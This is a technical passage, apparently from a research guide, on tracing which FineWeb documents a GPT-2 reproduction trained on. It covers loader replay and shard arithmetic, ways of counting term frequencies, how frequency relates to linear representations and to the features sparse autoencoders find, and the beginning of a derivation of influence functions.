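$$10{,}000 \times 524{,}288 = 5{,}242{,}880{,}000$$

tokens. If the loader reads shards of 100 million tokens in order, the next batch should start in the 53rd training shard, about 43% of the way through.

The shard is right, but the place within it is probably wrong. The number 524,288 doesn't divide evenly into 100 million. On eight graphics processors that load 64 sequences each, the loaders in llm.c and build-nanogpt take 190 full batches from a shard, skip the remaining 385,280 tokens, and open the next shard. After $s$ steps, the next batch therefore starts in training shard

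$$j = \lfloor s/190 \rfloor + 1$$

at token number

$$524{,}288 \times (s \bmod 190).$$

For $s = 10{,}000$ this again gives shard 53, but at token 62,914,560, so the simple calculation was off by 20 million tokens, or tens of thousands of documents. The size of the error depends on the hardware. A single processor that loads 64 sequences at a time reads in smaller pieces, so it skips only 57,600 tokens per shard.

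If a sample has 99 training shards of this size, the loader reaches the end of them after 18,810 steps. In a run of 19,073 steps, it then returns to the first shard and reads about 138 million tokens a second time. To count how often a phrase appeared in training, one would need to count its occurrences in those tokens twice.

To get from a position to a web page, the researcher returns to the original FineWeb sample. Each record gives the number of GPT-2 tokens in its text. If document $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, and the script adds one end-of-text token to each document, document $k$ starts at position

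$$o_k = \sum_{i<k} (n_i + 1)$$

in the full stream. The validation shard takes up the first 100 million positions, so training shard 53 starts at position 5.3 billion, and the batch starts at 5,362,914,560. The last document that starts at or before this position is the first one in the batch. Its record contains the address and crawl date. The batch also includes several hundred later documents, which follow in the same order as the records.

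This method is worth checking on a few documents first. The researcher can decode the tokens between two end-of-text markers and compare the result with the text in the record. If the two don't match, the shards may come from a different version of the sample, or the script may have processed the documents in another order.

### Replaying the loader

All of this assumes that the loader reads the shards in order. The llm.c code used for the May 2024 run did, and build-nanogpt does too. From about June 2024, llm.c shuffles the order of the training shards and the order of the batches within each one. The process controlling each graphics processor seeds its random-number generator with 42 plus the process's number, so the order is the same every time as long as the code, the shards and the number of processors stay the same.

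*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) restates the speedrun's rules in a prompt for AI agents, which forbids any change to the training and validation token streams. But contestants may change the batch size or the sequence length, so step 1,000 of one record can fall at a different point in the stream from step 1,000 of another.

The early nanochat models used a dataset called "fineweb-edu-100b-shuffle". Karpathy shuffled the documents before uploading them. The downloadable files are already in that order, so a researcher doesn't need the seed to recover it. But because nanochat trains its own tokenizer, the token counts in the FineWeb records don't give the right positions, and the researcher has to tokenize the text again with that tokenizer.

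Replaying the loader is easier than working out the order by hand. The researcher takes the version of the training script that produced the model, removes the parts that run and update the model, and has the loader write each batch to a file. Without the training, the script can finish quickly on an ordinary computer. For a shuffled run, the researcher should keep the original number of processes and run the loader once for each. The researcher also needs to know whether the original run crashed and restarted, because some loaders resume from a saved position while others begin again at the first shard.

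A researcher can use the training log to check a reconstructed batch. If the log gives the loss at step 10,000 and a checkpoint from just before that step is available, the researcher can run the checkpoint on the batch and compare the two losses. Losses on different batches usually differ in the second decimal place, so agreement to three or four decimals is strong evidence that the batch is correct. The *modded-nanogpt* runs are well logged. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, every record comes with its architecture, training curves and time.

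Training on exactly the same text in the same order doesn't recreate the same parameters. When djdumpling and his classmates ran the existing speedrun code ten times on the same training stream, the final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0015. Different random starting weights would be enough to cause this variation. The models are nearly equal in quality, but a particular feature may not appear in all of them.

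### Four levels of knowledge

"We know the training data" can mean at least four things.

- Corpus known: the name and version of the dataset, for example FineWeb 1.0.0. One can say what the model might have read.
- Sample known: the actual documents in the run. One can count how often the model met "Warsaw".
- Order known: the step at which the model read each document. One can compare the model before and after.
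- Source address recoverable: the web page and crawl date behind each piece of text. One can tell whether a claim came from an encyclopedia or a hotel site.

If the shuffling seed is missing but the sample is available, a researcher can trace every document to its website but can't tell at which training step the model read it. Someone who has the shards and the loader, but not the original records, can tell when the model read a passage but not where the passage came from.

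Public models vary a lot by these standards, and the HobbyLM family is one of the better documented. *HobbyLM* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that both models trained on FineWeb in the binary format of *modded-nanogpt*, with 1,048,576 tokens per step. The 130-million-parameter model took 9,537 steps, or 10 billion tokens. By step 5,000 it had read as many tokens as the llm.c run had by step 10,000, so step numbers can't be compared across runs without the batch sizes.

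Ganesan trained the 500-million-parameter model on about 40 billion tokens from FineWeb's 100-billion-token sample, without repeating any. If the loader read the shards in order, these tokens came from the first 400 or so. Ganesan then trained the model for 2,000 more steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, on longer sequences, and later extended the sequences again. An exact count for the final model has to include the text from these later stages, and depends on whether that text was new or repeated.

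*NanoGPT Speedrun*, a small project by the user lemonteaa on Hugging Face, includes a baseline based on the speedrun code. The notes give 3,200 steps and a batch size of 32 but not the number of tokens per step, which leaves the total uncertain by a factor of 16. If each step used 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the model read about 105 million tokens, roughly one shard. If 32 is only the number of sequences processed at once, and each update used 524,288 tokens as in the llm.c recipe, the model read about 1.7 billion. The larger total is more likely because each step took four seconds on an L40S graphics processor, which would be very slow for 32,768 tokens, but checking the script would settle the question.

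Nanochat's finished chatbots are trained on more than their pretraining corpus. In the default recipe, after pretraining on FineWeb-Edu, the model trains on 568,000 more examples, mostly conversations but also 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 8,000 school maths problems. A last stage adds 21,400 examples, including science questions from the ARC training sets. If the chatbot states an odd fact about Warsaw, the source could be in any of these stages.

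ftajwar, in *d24-climbmix-100b*, offers a model with the nanochat design and 750 million parameters. Its description is clear about the source of the text, about 100 billion tokens of ClimbMix. A quarter of ClimbMix is still a large set of documents to narrow down.

| Model or run | Corpus | Sample | Order | Source addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | WebText, unreleased | No | No | No |
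| llm.c, May 2024 | FineWeb | Yes | Yes | Yes, from token positions |
| Ganesan's HobbyLM-500M | FineWeb | About 40 of 100 billion tokens | Only with the loader code | Yes, with the original sample |
| lemonteaa's baseline | Probably FineWeb | Probably, with the script | Probably, with the script | Yes, if the sample is right |
| Dobson's nanochat model | FineWeb-Edu and chat data | Probably, if he used the defaults | Probably, with the code | Mostly, by matching text |
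| ftajwar's ClimbMix model | ClimbMix | About 100 of 400 billion tokens | Only with the loader code | Depends on ClimbMix's records |

The ratings marked "probably" could improve if whoever publishes a model added a few lines listing the dataset version, the commit (the saved version of the code) and the exact command. Without these details, a later reader has to guess which defaults applied at the time.

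### When shards have no addresses and checkpoints are missing

The lack of addresses in a shard is usually only an inconvenience, because a researcher who has the original sample can recover them from token positions, as above, or by searching for the text. GPT-2's tokenizer is lossless, so decoding the tokens gives back the exact text. The researcher can then compute a hash of each document, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and look it up in a table of hashes made from FineWeb.

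Duplicated text is harder to trace. If identical text appears under two addresses and only one record is in the sample, a search of all of FineWeb will return both, and the hash can't distinguish them because the characters are the same. Which address is correct matters only for some questions, such as how much a model learned from one newspaper. If someone has kept the original sample, the text's position in it identifies the correct record.

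Missing checkpoints are a more serious loss. Suppose a researcher finds that the model read a long article about Poland at step 10,000, and that the finished model has a feature for Polish cities. Checkpoints from just before and after the article would show whether the feature already existed and whether it changed, but the final model alone can't show either.

Checkpoint spacing limits how precise such a comparison can be. lemonteaa saved a checkpoint every 320 steps, which would be about 168 million tokens at the larger batch size. A change between one checkpoint and the next could come from any of a few hundred thousand documents, or from all of them together. The Hugging Face test models have checkpoints about every 2 billion tokens, which is more text than some speedrun models were trained on in total.

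Speed contests give people little reason to save intermediate checkpoints, since writing files takes time and only the final score counts. The training command in Mintlify's guide to the nanochat leaderboard includes the setting "--save-every=-1", which appears to turn these checkpoints off.

Storing checkpoints of GPT-2 small is manageable. The parameters take up about 500 MB at four bytes each, so saving them after every shard of a 10-billion-token run would take about 50 GB. Saving the optimiser's running averages too, which are needed to resume training exactly, would bring the total to about 150 GB. If nobody saved the checkpoints, a researcher can repeat the run for about 20 dollars and save them this time, but they will belong to a new model. The researcher can use them to learn when a feature tends to form with this data and recipe, but not when it formed in the published model.

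## Do a model's features follow how often things occur in its data?

In the models researchers have tested, features do follow how often things occur in the training data, at least roughly. The more often a fact occurred in training, the more likely the model is to represent it simply, and SAEs find features for common concepts before rare ones. Most of this evidence comes from models at least eight times as large as GPT-2 small, trained on other corpora. A GPT-2 reproduction trained on FineWeb would be a good test of whether the pattern holds in a small model, because anyone can count how often something occurs in its training data.

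### Words, concepts and activations

Researchers use "frequency" for at least three different numbers. Term frequency is how many times a string such as "Warsaw" occurs in the corpus. Concept frequency is how many times the corpus refers to the city, by any name. Activation density is the share of a sample's tokens on which a feature is active.

Suppose "Warsaw" occurs 50,000 times in a 10-billion-token sample, or 5 times per million tokens. If a tenth of these mentions are about Warsaw, Indiana, and 15,000 other references to the Polish city use phrases like "the Polish capital", the city's concept frequency is 6 per million. A feature for the city might stay active for 20 tokens after each reference, which gives a density of 120 per million. On a sample of travel pages, the density could be ten times higher with the same model and training data.

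A computer can count terms exactly, but counting concepts takes some judgement, such as deciding whether "the Warsaw Pact" counts as a reference to the city. A practical approach is to count the term and then read a random sample of the matches. If 180 of 200 passages are about the right Warsaw, the true share is probably between 85% and 93%. This method doesn't measure how many references to the city never use its name.

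### Three ways to count

An inverted index, like the index of a book, lists the documents that contain each word. To find documents that mention both Poland and Warsaw, a program keeps only the documents that appear on both words' lists. Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, uses an inverted index and can also match inexact spellings, which is useful for names.

A suffix array is better for exact phrases. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow from there. Take the text "to be or not to be", with positions numbered from 1 to 6. The sorted order is

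- be (6)
- be or not to be (2)
- not to be (4)
- or not to be (3)
- to be (5)
- to be or not to be (1)

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, as the two for "to be" are. To count a phrase, the program only has to find the first and last match, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. With 10 billion positions, each search takes about 34 steps. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine of this kind, along with a Python package for building new indexes.

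Infini-gram handles pairs of words less well than single phrases. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, it counts a pair only if the two words are within 100 tokens of each other, a limit that users can raise to 1,000. If a word has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. This can give a count of zero even for ordinary pairs such as "birds" and "oil", probably because two small samples rarely overlap. If each word occurs in 5 million documents, the engine examines 1% of each set, and a document with both words has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in both samples. A count of zero for "Poland" and "Warsaw" would therefore be no evidence that the two words rarely occur together.

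The third method is to count what each training sequence contains. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, wrote a program for this and used it to search for about 10,000 terms in roughly 2 trillion tokens, which took about a day on 900 processors. A 10-billion-token sample is 200 times smaller, so a single 24-core machine should take about four and a half hours.

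Counting co-occurrences within training sequences most closely matches what the model was trained on. If a long document has "Poland" in its first paragraph and "Warsaw" 3,000 tokens later, an index of whole documents records a co-occurrence, but the two words never appear together in a GPT-2 sequence, which is limited to 1,024 tokens. Merullo and colleagues compared their sequence counts with those from a document index and found a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 0.94, so the index overstated co-occurrence by about 6%. Their models use longer sequences than GPT-2 does, so the gap is probably wider for a GPT-2 reproduction. Counting within sequences also gives a count for every training step, which an index of the whole corpus can't provide.

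### Which indexes cover FineWeb, and what it takes to build one

As of June 2026, Infini-gram's list of public indexes includes the Pile, C4, RedPajama and several corpora behind the OLMo models, but not FineWeb. Infini-gram mini is a more compact version of the engine. Its *API Endpoint* also omits FineWeb, but lists seven unfiltered Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. FineWeb 1.4.0 draws on the same crawls up to June, but a phrase that is common in the raw crawl may be rare in FineWeb, especially if it comes from menus or cookie notices. The snapshots are also too recent to have been used in the llm.c run of May 2024.

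Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, used Elasticsearch to index 8.6 trillion tokens of training data for Apertus, a Swiss family of language models. About 4.8 trillion of these tokens come from the looser version of FineWeb-Edu, which includes only the FineWeb pages with an educational score of at least 2. The Apertus developers had already removed some copyrighted text and all websites that had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025, so counts from this index will be lower than counts from Hugging Face's own files.

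For a reproduction trained on 10 billion tokens, indexing the exact sample is easier. The tokens take up 20 GB at two bytes each. The suffix array needs one entry per token. Four bytes can distinguish only about 4.3 billion positions, so each entry needs five bytes, and the array takes up 50 GB. The whole index would take up about 70 GB, plus a little for document boundaries.

The size of an existing index is consistent with this estimate. UIC-R2-lab's *Infini-gram Wikipedia Index* is about 38 GB, including a 26 GB suffix array. At five bytes per entry, the array covers about 5.2 billion tokens, and their text would add another 10.4 GB.

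Infini-gram mini needs less space, about 0.45 bytes of index for each byte of text. Ten billion tokens of English take up 40 or 50 GB, so the index would be around 20 GB. However, infini-gram mini only counts single strings and is case-sensitive. It could count how often "Warsaw" occurs in the sample, but not how often it occurs near "Poland".

Building an Elasticsearch index of the sample shouldn't take long either. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues expected to index at most around 10,000 documents per second on the Swiss supercomputer they used. The sample has perhaps 15 million documents, so indexing it at that speed would take about 25 minutes. An ordinary machine would be slower, but the job is small, and the team published its code.

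### How often a fact has to occur

Merullo and colleagues studied why language models represent some kinds of facts in a simple, linear way and not others. They took 25 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, with 10,488 different subjects and objects in all. They left one relation, a landmark's continent, out of the analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They used OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on its corpus Dolma, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile.

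To see what "linear" means here, take the prompt "The capital of Poland is". Let $s$ be the activations at "Poland" in a middle layer. Let $o$ be the activations at the end of the prompt in the last layer, from which the model predicts "Warsaw". The layers in between compute some complicated function $o = F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. A linear relational embedding replaces this function with one matrix and one vector for the whole relation:

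$$F(s,c) \approx Ws + b$$

To find $W$, the researchers take several examples of the relation and compute the Jacobian $J_i$ for each, a matrix that describes how a small change to each number in $s$ would change each number in $o$. They then average:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(F(s_i,c_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

Merullo and colleagues used $n = 8$. If the resulting $W$ and $b$ also map "Estonia" to "Tallinn" and "Burkina Faso" to "Ouagadougou", the model has one simple rule for capitals in general.

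The causality score tests whether the model depends on this rule. A researcher uses $W$ in reverse to work out what change to the activations at "Poland" should make the model answer "Tallinn". They then make the change and check the answer. The score is the share of such edits that work. Merullo and colleagues preferred this score to checking whether $Ws + b$ gives the same answer as the model, because a barely trained model that gives one answer to everything is easy to imitate.

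A relation's causality score correlated strongly with how often its subjects and objects occurred together in training (0.82). It correlated less with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). So how often "Poland" and "Warsaw" occur together seems to matter more than how common either one is.

The team also looked for the average co-occurrence count above which a relation's causality score exceeds 0.9. The last column converts these thresholds into rates for a model trained on only 10 billion tokens.

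| Model | Corpus | Average co-occurrences per pair | Rate in 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | about 1,000 | one per 10 million tokens |
| GPT-J | The Pile | about 2,000 | one per 5 million tokens |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | about 4,000 | one per 2.5 million tokens |

For the OLMo models, the study used eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens usually had a high score already, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the stage of training. Fewer facts would probably pass the threshold in a small reproduction, since a pair with 4,000 co-occurrences in 2 trillion tokens would have about 20 in 10 billion tokens of the same text.

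Merullo and colleagues didn't test a model as small as GPT-2 small. Extending a line through the two OLMo models (on logarithmic scales) down to 124 million parameters gives a threshold of very roughly 18,000 co-occurrences, or one per 560,000 tokens. I would not put much weight on this estimate, because it rests on two points and GPT-J needed twice as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B despite being nearly as large. GPT-2 small may have no threshold if it is too weak to learn most of these relations.

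The thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so they don't mean that the model needs 1,000 examples of every fact. A relation can have a high average because of a few famous pairs. The sample is also small, with 24 relations. Each was measured at up to eight checkpoints, so many of the data points are the same relation at different checkpoints.

A model can know a relation without having a linear rule for it. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B had a causality score of 44% for this relation. Yet with five examples in the prompt, it answered 84% of the questions correctly, so it must have some other way of storing or working out the answers.

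The correlation was also weaker outside encyclopaedic facts, at 0.42 for eight common-sense relations such as the colour of a fruit. Co-occurrence may be a poor measure for these relations, because a model can learn what a historian does from text that doesn't contain the phrase in the researchers' list.

This evidence is all correlational, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. Country capitals are more common than constellations, but they also differ in other ways that might make them easier to represent. A direct test would be to train the same model on data with fewer mentions of some capitals. The team considered this too expensive for its models, but it is affordable for a GPT-2 reproduction that costs 20 dollars.

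### Estimating frequencies in data that nobody can search

If facts that occur often in the training data have a detectable effect on the model, one might be able to infer their frequency from that effect. That would be useful for the original GPT-2, because only OpenAI can count how often facts occur in its training text.

Merullo and colleagues tried this with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it to predict how often a term such as "The Beatles" occurs in Dolma from measurements of OLMo-7B. One version used only OLMo-7B's accuracy and its confidence in the right answer. The other also used causality and similar scores for the linear rule. They tested both versions on relations that the forest had not trained on.

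With the linear scores, about 70% of the predictions for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. The mean error was 2.1 on a natural logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 8. Without the linear scores, it was 4.2, or a factor of about 67, so a model's confidence alone is nearly useless for estimating these counts. The forest did much worse at predicting how often two terms occur together, and was barely better than always guessing the average.

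The method also worked to some extent on a different model. A forest trained on OLMo and tested on GPT-J predicted 65% of object frequencies to within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for guessing the average. A forest trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo got 49%, compared with 41% for guessing the average, but the uncertainty on each figure is more than 10 points, so that difference could be chance.

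Individual predictions can be very far off. The forest estimated that "Boötes" occurs about 975,000 times in the Pile, but it occurs 2,817 times. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but the forest predicted 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she is Prince Harry's. Anyone who applies this method to OpenAI's GPT-2 should average over many facts and report a range.

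FineWeb reproductions could make the method more credible for GPT-2. A researcher could fit the forest on a reproduction trained on FineWeb and test it on one trained on FineWeb-Edu, since the true counts are available for both datasets. If the method works there, it might work on the original GPT-2, although the researcher would need to estimate how many tokens OpenAI trained that model on. If it fails between two reproductions of the same size, there is no point in trying it on WebText.

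### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

A linear relational embedding comes from the model's own computation, whereas SAE features come from a second round of training on a second sample of text, and how often things occur in that sample matters too.

In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs of several sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that rarer concepts systematically needed larger SAEs to have features of their own. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, mention a similar result for San Francisco, where some neighbourhoods had features but coffee shops and street intersections did not. They take from Anthropic's work the rule of thumb that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may need an SAE with a billion features.

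If this rule held for GPT-2 small, an SAE with 25,000 features would only be reliable for concepts that occur at least once in 25,000 tokens. Warsaw, at 5 or 6 occurrences per million tokens in the example above, would need nearly 200,000 features. A pair of words at OLMo-1B's threshold, one per 2.5 million tokens, would need 2.5 million features. The comparison is crude because the two thresholds are for different kinds of representation in different models. But it suggests that a model could learn many things that are far too rare for its SAE to represent reliably.

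In the best case, the rule follows from a simple calculation. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suppose that feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens. Each time it is active, the SAE incurs a penalty of 1 if it has no dictionary entry for the feature, or a smaller penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. An entry therefore reduces the average penalty per token by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so an SAE with $N$ entries minimizes its penalty by using them for the $N$ most common features.

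Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the word at rank $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Michaud and colleagues assume something similar for features, with a slightly steeper decline:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

The loss from all the missing features is then proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, an SAE needs four times as many entries to halve this loss. Each new entry helps less than the previous one because it goes to a rarer feature.

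This best case requires every feature to be a single direction. Some features may be curves or surfaces, and the months of the year, for example, could lie on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with four entries, or reconstruct it more accurately with dozens that each cover a short arc. If the loss from such a feature falls slowly, in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$ for $n$ entries, and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the SAE may reduce its loss more by cutting a common circle into finer arcs than by learning a rare concept. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

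Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes that varied in size as well as direction, adding entries soon stopped helping, which would avoid the problem. Still, the possibility means that larger SAEs are not guaranteed to find rarer concepts, and a frequency study should check whether they do.

### Two SAEs trained on the same model can disagree

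SAE training starts from random numbers, so a feature found in one run may be missing from the next. *Position* (2025), which argues that consistency should be a standard test of SAEs, reports that features differ between runs even when the data and design are identical.

Its measure of consistency pairs the features of two SAEs one to one, as closely as possible, and averages the similarity of the paired directions. A score of 1 means the two SAEs have the same set of feature directions. TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once, scored about 0.80 on language-model activations and 0.97 on artificial data under ideal conditions. A score of 0.80 could come from three quarters of the features matching perfectly and the rest having a similarity of 0.2, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the features are the same. Consistency depended on frequency in both the artificial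 and the real data.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE of size $m$ will recover feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. In other words, a feature has to be common compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary put together. A larger SAE has a smaller remainder, so it should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

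They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, and common features were more likely to have one. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method. Both models tested were embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. The percentages may not apply to GPT-2, which produces a vector at every token and uses it to predict the next token.

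These results make SAEs look more reliable than *Position* does, but the two are compatible. If most of the disagreement is about rare features, an SAE can be reliable for a broad feature like "this text is about food" and unreliable for a rare one like Ouagadougou. Peng and colleagues also found a broad feature that disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and came back in large ones. It no longer disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, so a missing feature may be due to the SAE's settings.

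A real model's true features are unknown, so it is hard to tell how many an SAE has missed. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, and their frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve. None of the SAE designs tested recovered the features perfectly. The design that found the true features best was poor at reconstructing the activations, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The test is also fairly easy for rare features, because the lowest base frequency is 1 in 2,000, about a hundred times that of Warsaw in the example.

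For rare concepts, it's worth training several SAEs. If a concept has a 30% chance of getting a feature in any one run, the chance that five independent runs all miss it is $0.7^5$, or about 17%, compared with 70% for a single run.

### When the SAE misses something that the model knows

An SAE usually trains on much less text than the model did. A concept that occurs 4,000 times in a 10-billion-token training run would occur only about 120 times in a 300-million-token sample of the same data. If the SAE has no feature for the concept, it may have had too few examples to learn one.

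The SAE's training data can also differ from the model's. An SAE trained on OpenWebText and applied to a FineWeb model will favour features that are common in OpenWebText. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this objection to the billion-feature rule, because SAEs find the features of whatever dataset they are given, and a concept that is rare on the web need not be rare in that dataset.

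Muhamed and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They started with an existing 16,384-feature SAE, trained on OpenWebText, for Google's Gemma 2B. They used a small set of physics text to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in OpenWebText, then continued training the SAE on those tokens. For comparison, they continued training another copy on ordinary OpenWebText. They then counted how many words from physics papers were among the ten tokens that at least one feature promoted most strongly.

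The SAE trained on physics data covered clearly more of the rare words, many of which were physics terms. Gemma was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the SAE's own data. The measure is somewhat indirect, because a feature can promote the word "boson" without representing the concept. But the result is good evidence that a researcher can't conclude from one general-purpose SAE that a model has no feature for something.

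### How to run the study on a FineWeb-trained GPT-2

The llm.c model of May 2024 is a natural choice for a careful study of this question, because its 10 billion training tokens and their order can be recovered.

1. Choose a few hundred concepts before looking at any features. They should cover a wide range of frequencies, from perhaps 100 to 1 million occurrences. It helps to choose names with similar numbers of tokens, because otherwise rare names will mostly be long ones.
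2. Replay the data loader and count each name, and each pair such as Poland and Warsaw, within the 1,024-token sequences. GPT-2's tokenizer treats a word differently after a space and at the start of a line, so the search needs both forms. Read a sample of matches for each name to estimate the concept frequency.
3. Test whether the model can complete sentences about each concept, and compute the linear relational embeddings. Merullo and colleagues found that these work about as well when the eight examples are ones that the model gets wrong, which is fortunate for a model as weak as GPT-2 small.
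4. Train SAEs of several sizes, with at least five random seeds each, on a random sample of the same FineWeb data. Record how often each concept occurs in that sample.
5. Train another set of SAEs on text with many more mentions of the rare concepts.
6. Train a linear probe for each concept. This is a simple classifier that tries to tell from the activations whether a passage is about the concept, using labelled examples.
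7. Plot the share of concepts that have a feature against the logarithm of their frequency in the model's training data.

Step 5 is essential, though it is the step most likely to be skipped. An SAE trained on a random sample gets each concept in the same proportion as the model did. If rare concepts then have no features, there is no way to tell whether the model or the SAE had too few examples of them. Training SAEs on text enriched with rare concepts distinguishes these two explanations.

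The probes also need a control. Every token has its own embedding, so a probe can detect "Warsaw" even in a model with random weights. A better test would use passages that describe the city without naming it, and would also run the probes on an untrained model for comparison.

| Ordinary SAEs | Enriched SAEs | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Feature | Works | The model represents the concept, and ordinary SAEs are good enough to find it |
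| No feature | Feature | Works | The ordinary SAEs were too small or saw too few examples |
| No feature | No feature | Works | The model has the information, but not as a single feature that SAEs can isolate |
| No feature | No feature | Fails | The model probably has no linear representation of the concept |

The definition of "has a feature" should make chance matches unlikely. Among 25,000 features, about 1,250 would pass a 5% significance test for a link with Warsaw by chance alone. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) creates a fake partner for every feature, with the same correlations but no real link to the target, and counts a feature only if it predicts the target clearly better than its partner does. In Pythia-70M, which is even smaller than GPT-2 small, 129 of 512 features passed this test for the sentiment of film reviews. But those 512 were the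 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768, and selecting them this way would exclude most of the rare features that a frequency study is about.

Peng and colleagues used a simpler safeguard. They used one set of labelled texts to pick the best feature for each concept and another to score it. A feature that matched Warsaw only by luck would do badly on the second set.

If the final plot shows a clear frequency threshold, the researcher can test it by removing enough mentions of a few common cities to put them below the threshold, then retraining the model. If frequency is the cause, the retrained model should lack features for those cities but still have them for similar cities.

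## Which training documents are responsible for an output?

A training document is responsible for an output if the model would have behaved differently without it. Searching for text that resembles the output takes much less compute than testing this, but it doesn't show whether the text affected the model. If a GPT-2 reproduction completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", a search of its FineWeb sample may return hundreds of pages that state the fact. Some of them probably changed the model very little, because it had already learned the answer before it was trained on them.

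### Text that looks like the output

Exact-match tracing looks for the longest word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text. A suffix array makes this fast, and the FineWeb record gives the web address of each match. If a model produces a 40-word sentence that occurs once in its training text, copying is by far the most likely explanation. A match for "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" is much weaker evidence. Many pages contain those words, and the model could also have learned the fact from "the Polish capital, Warsaw", which the search would miss.

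BM25, a ranking formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, is more tolerant. It scores a document $D$ by the query words it contains:

$$\text{score}(D) = \sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f_w\,(k_1+1)}{f_w + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

Here $f_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the document, and $\text{idf}(w)$ is large for rare words and small for common ones such as "the". With the usual settings of $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, one mention of "Warsaw" in a document of average length counts as 1, three mentions count as 1.67, and thirty count as 2.38. A page that mentions both Poland and Warsaw a few times will therefore usually score higher than a page that repeats "Warsaw" thirty times.

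Neither method uses the model, so both would return the same documents for a trained GPT-2 and for one with random weights. They can still rule out sources when the training sample is available, because a page outside the sample can't have influenced the model.

The direct way to establish cause is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the outputs. At $20 a run, doing this for each of the roughly 15 million documents in a 10-billion-token sample would cost about $300 million. Influence functions are meant to estimate the result from a single trained model.

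### From leaving one document out to a formula

Koh and Liang adapted influence functions from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive them as follows. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

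Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model, and $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ completely. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L(z_i,\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ shows how the parameters respond to the extra weight:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

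$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. Removing $z$ changes $\epsilon$ by $-1/n$, so it moves the parameters by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. The effect on the loss for a query $z'$, such as the sentence about Poland, is then

$$L(z',\theta_{-z}) - L(z',\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

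The influence score is the same expression without the factor $1/n$. A positive score means removing $z$ should raise the loss on the query, so $z$ helped the model predict the query.

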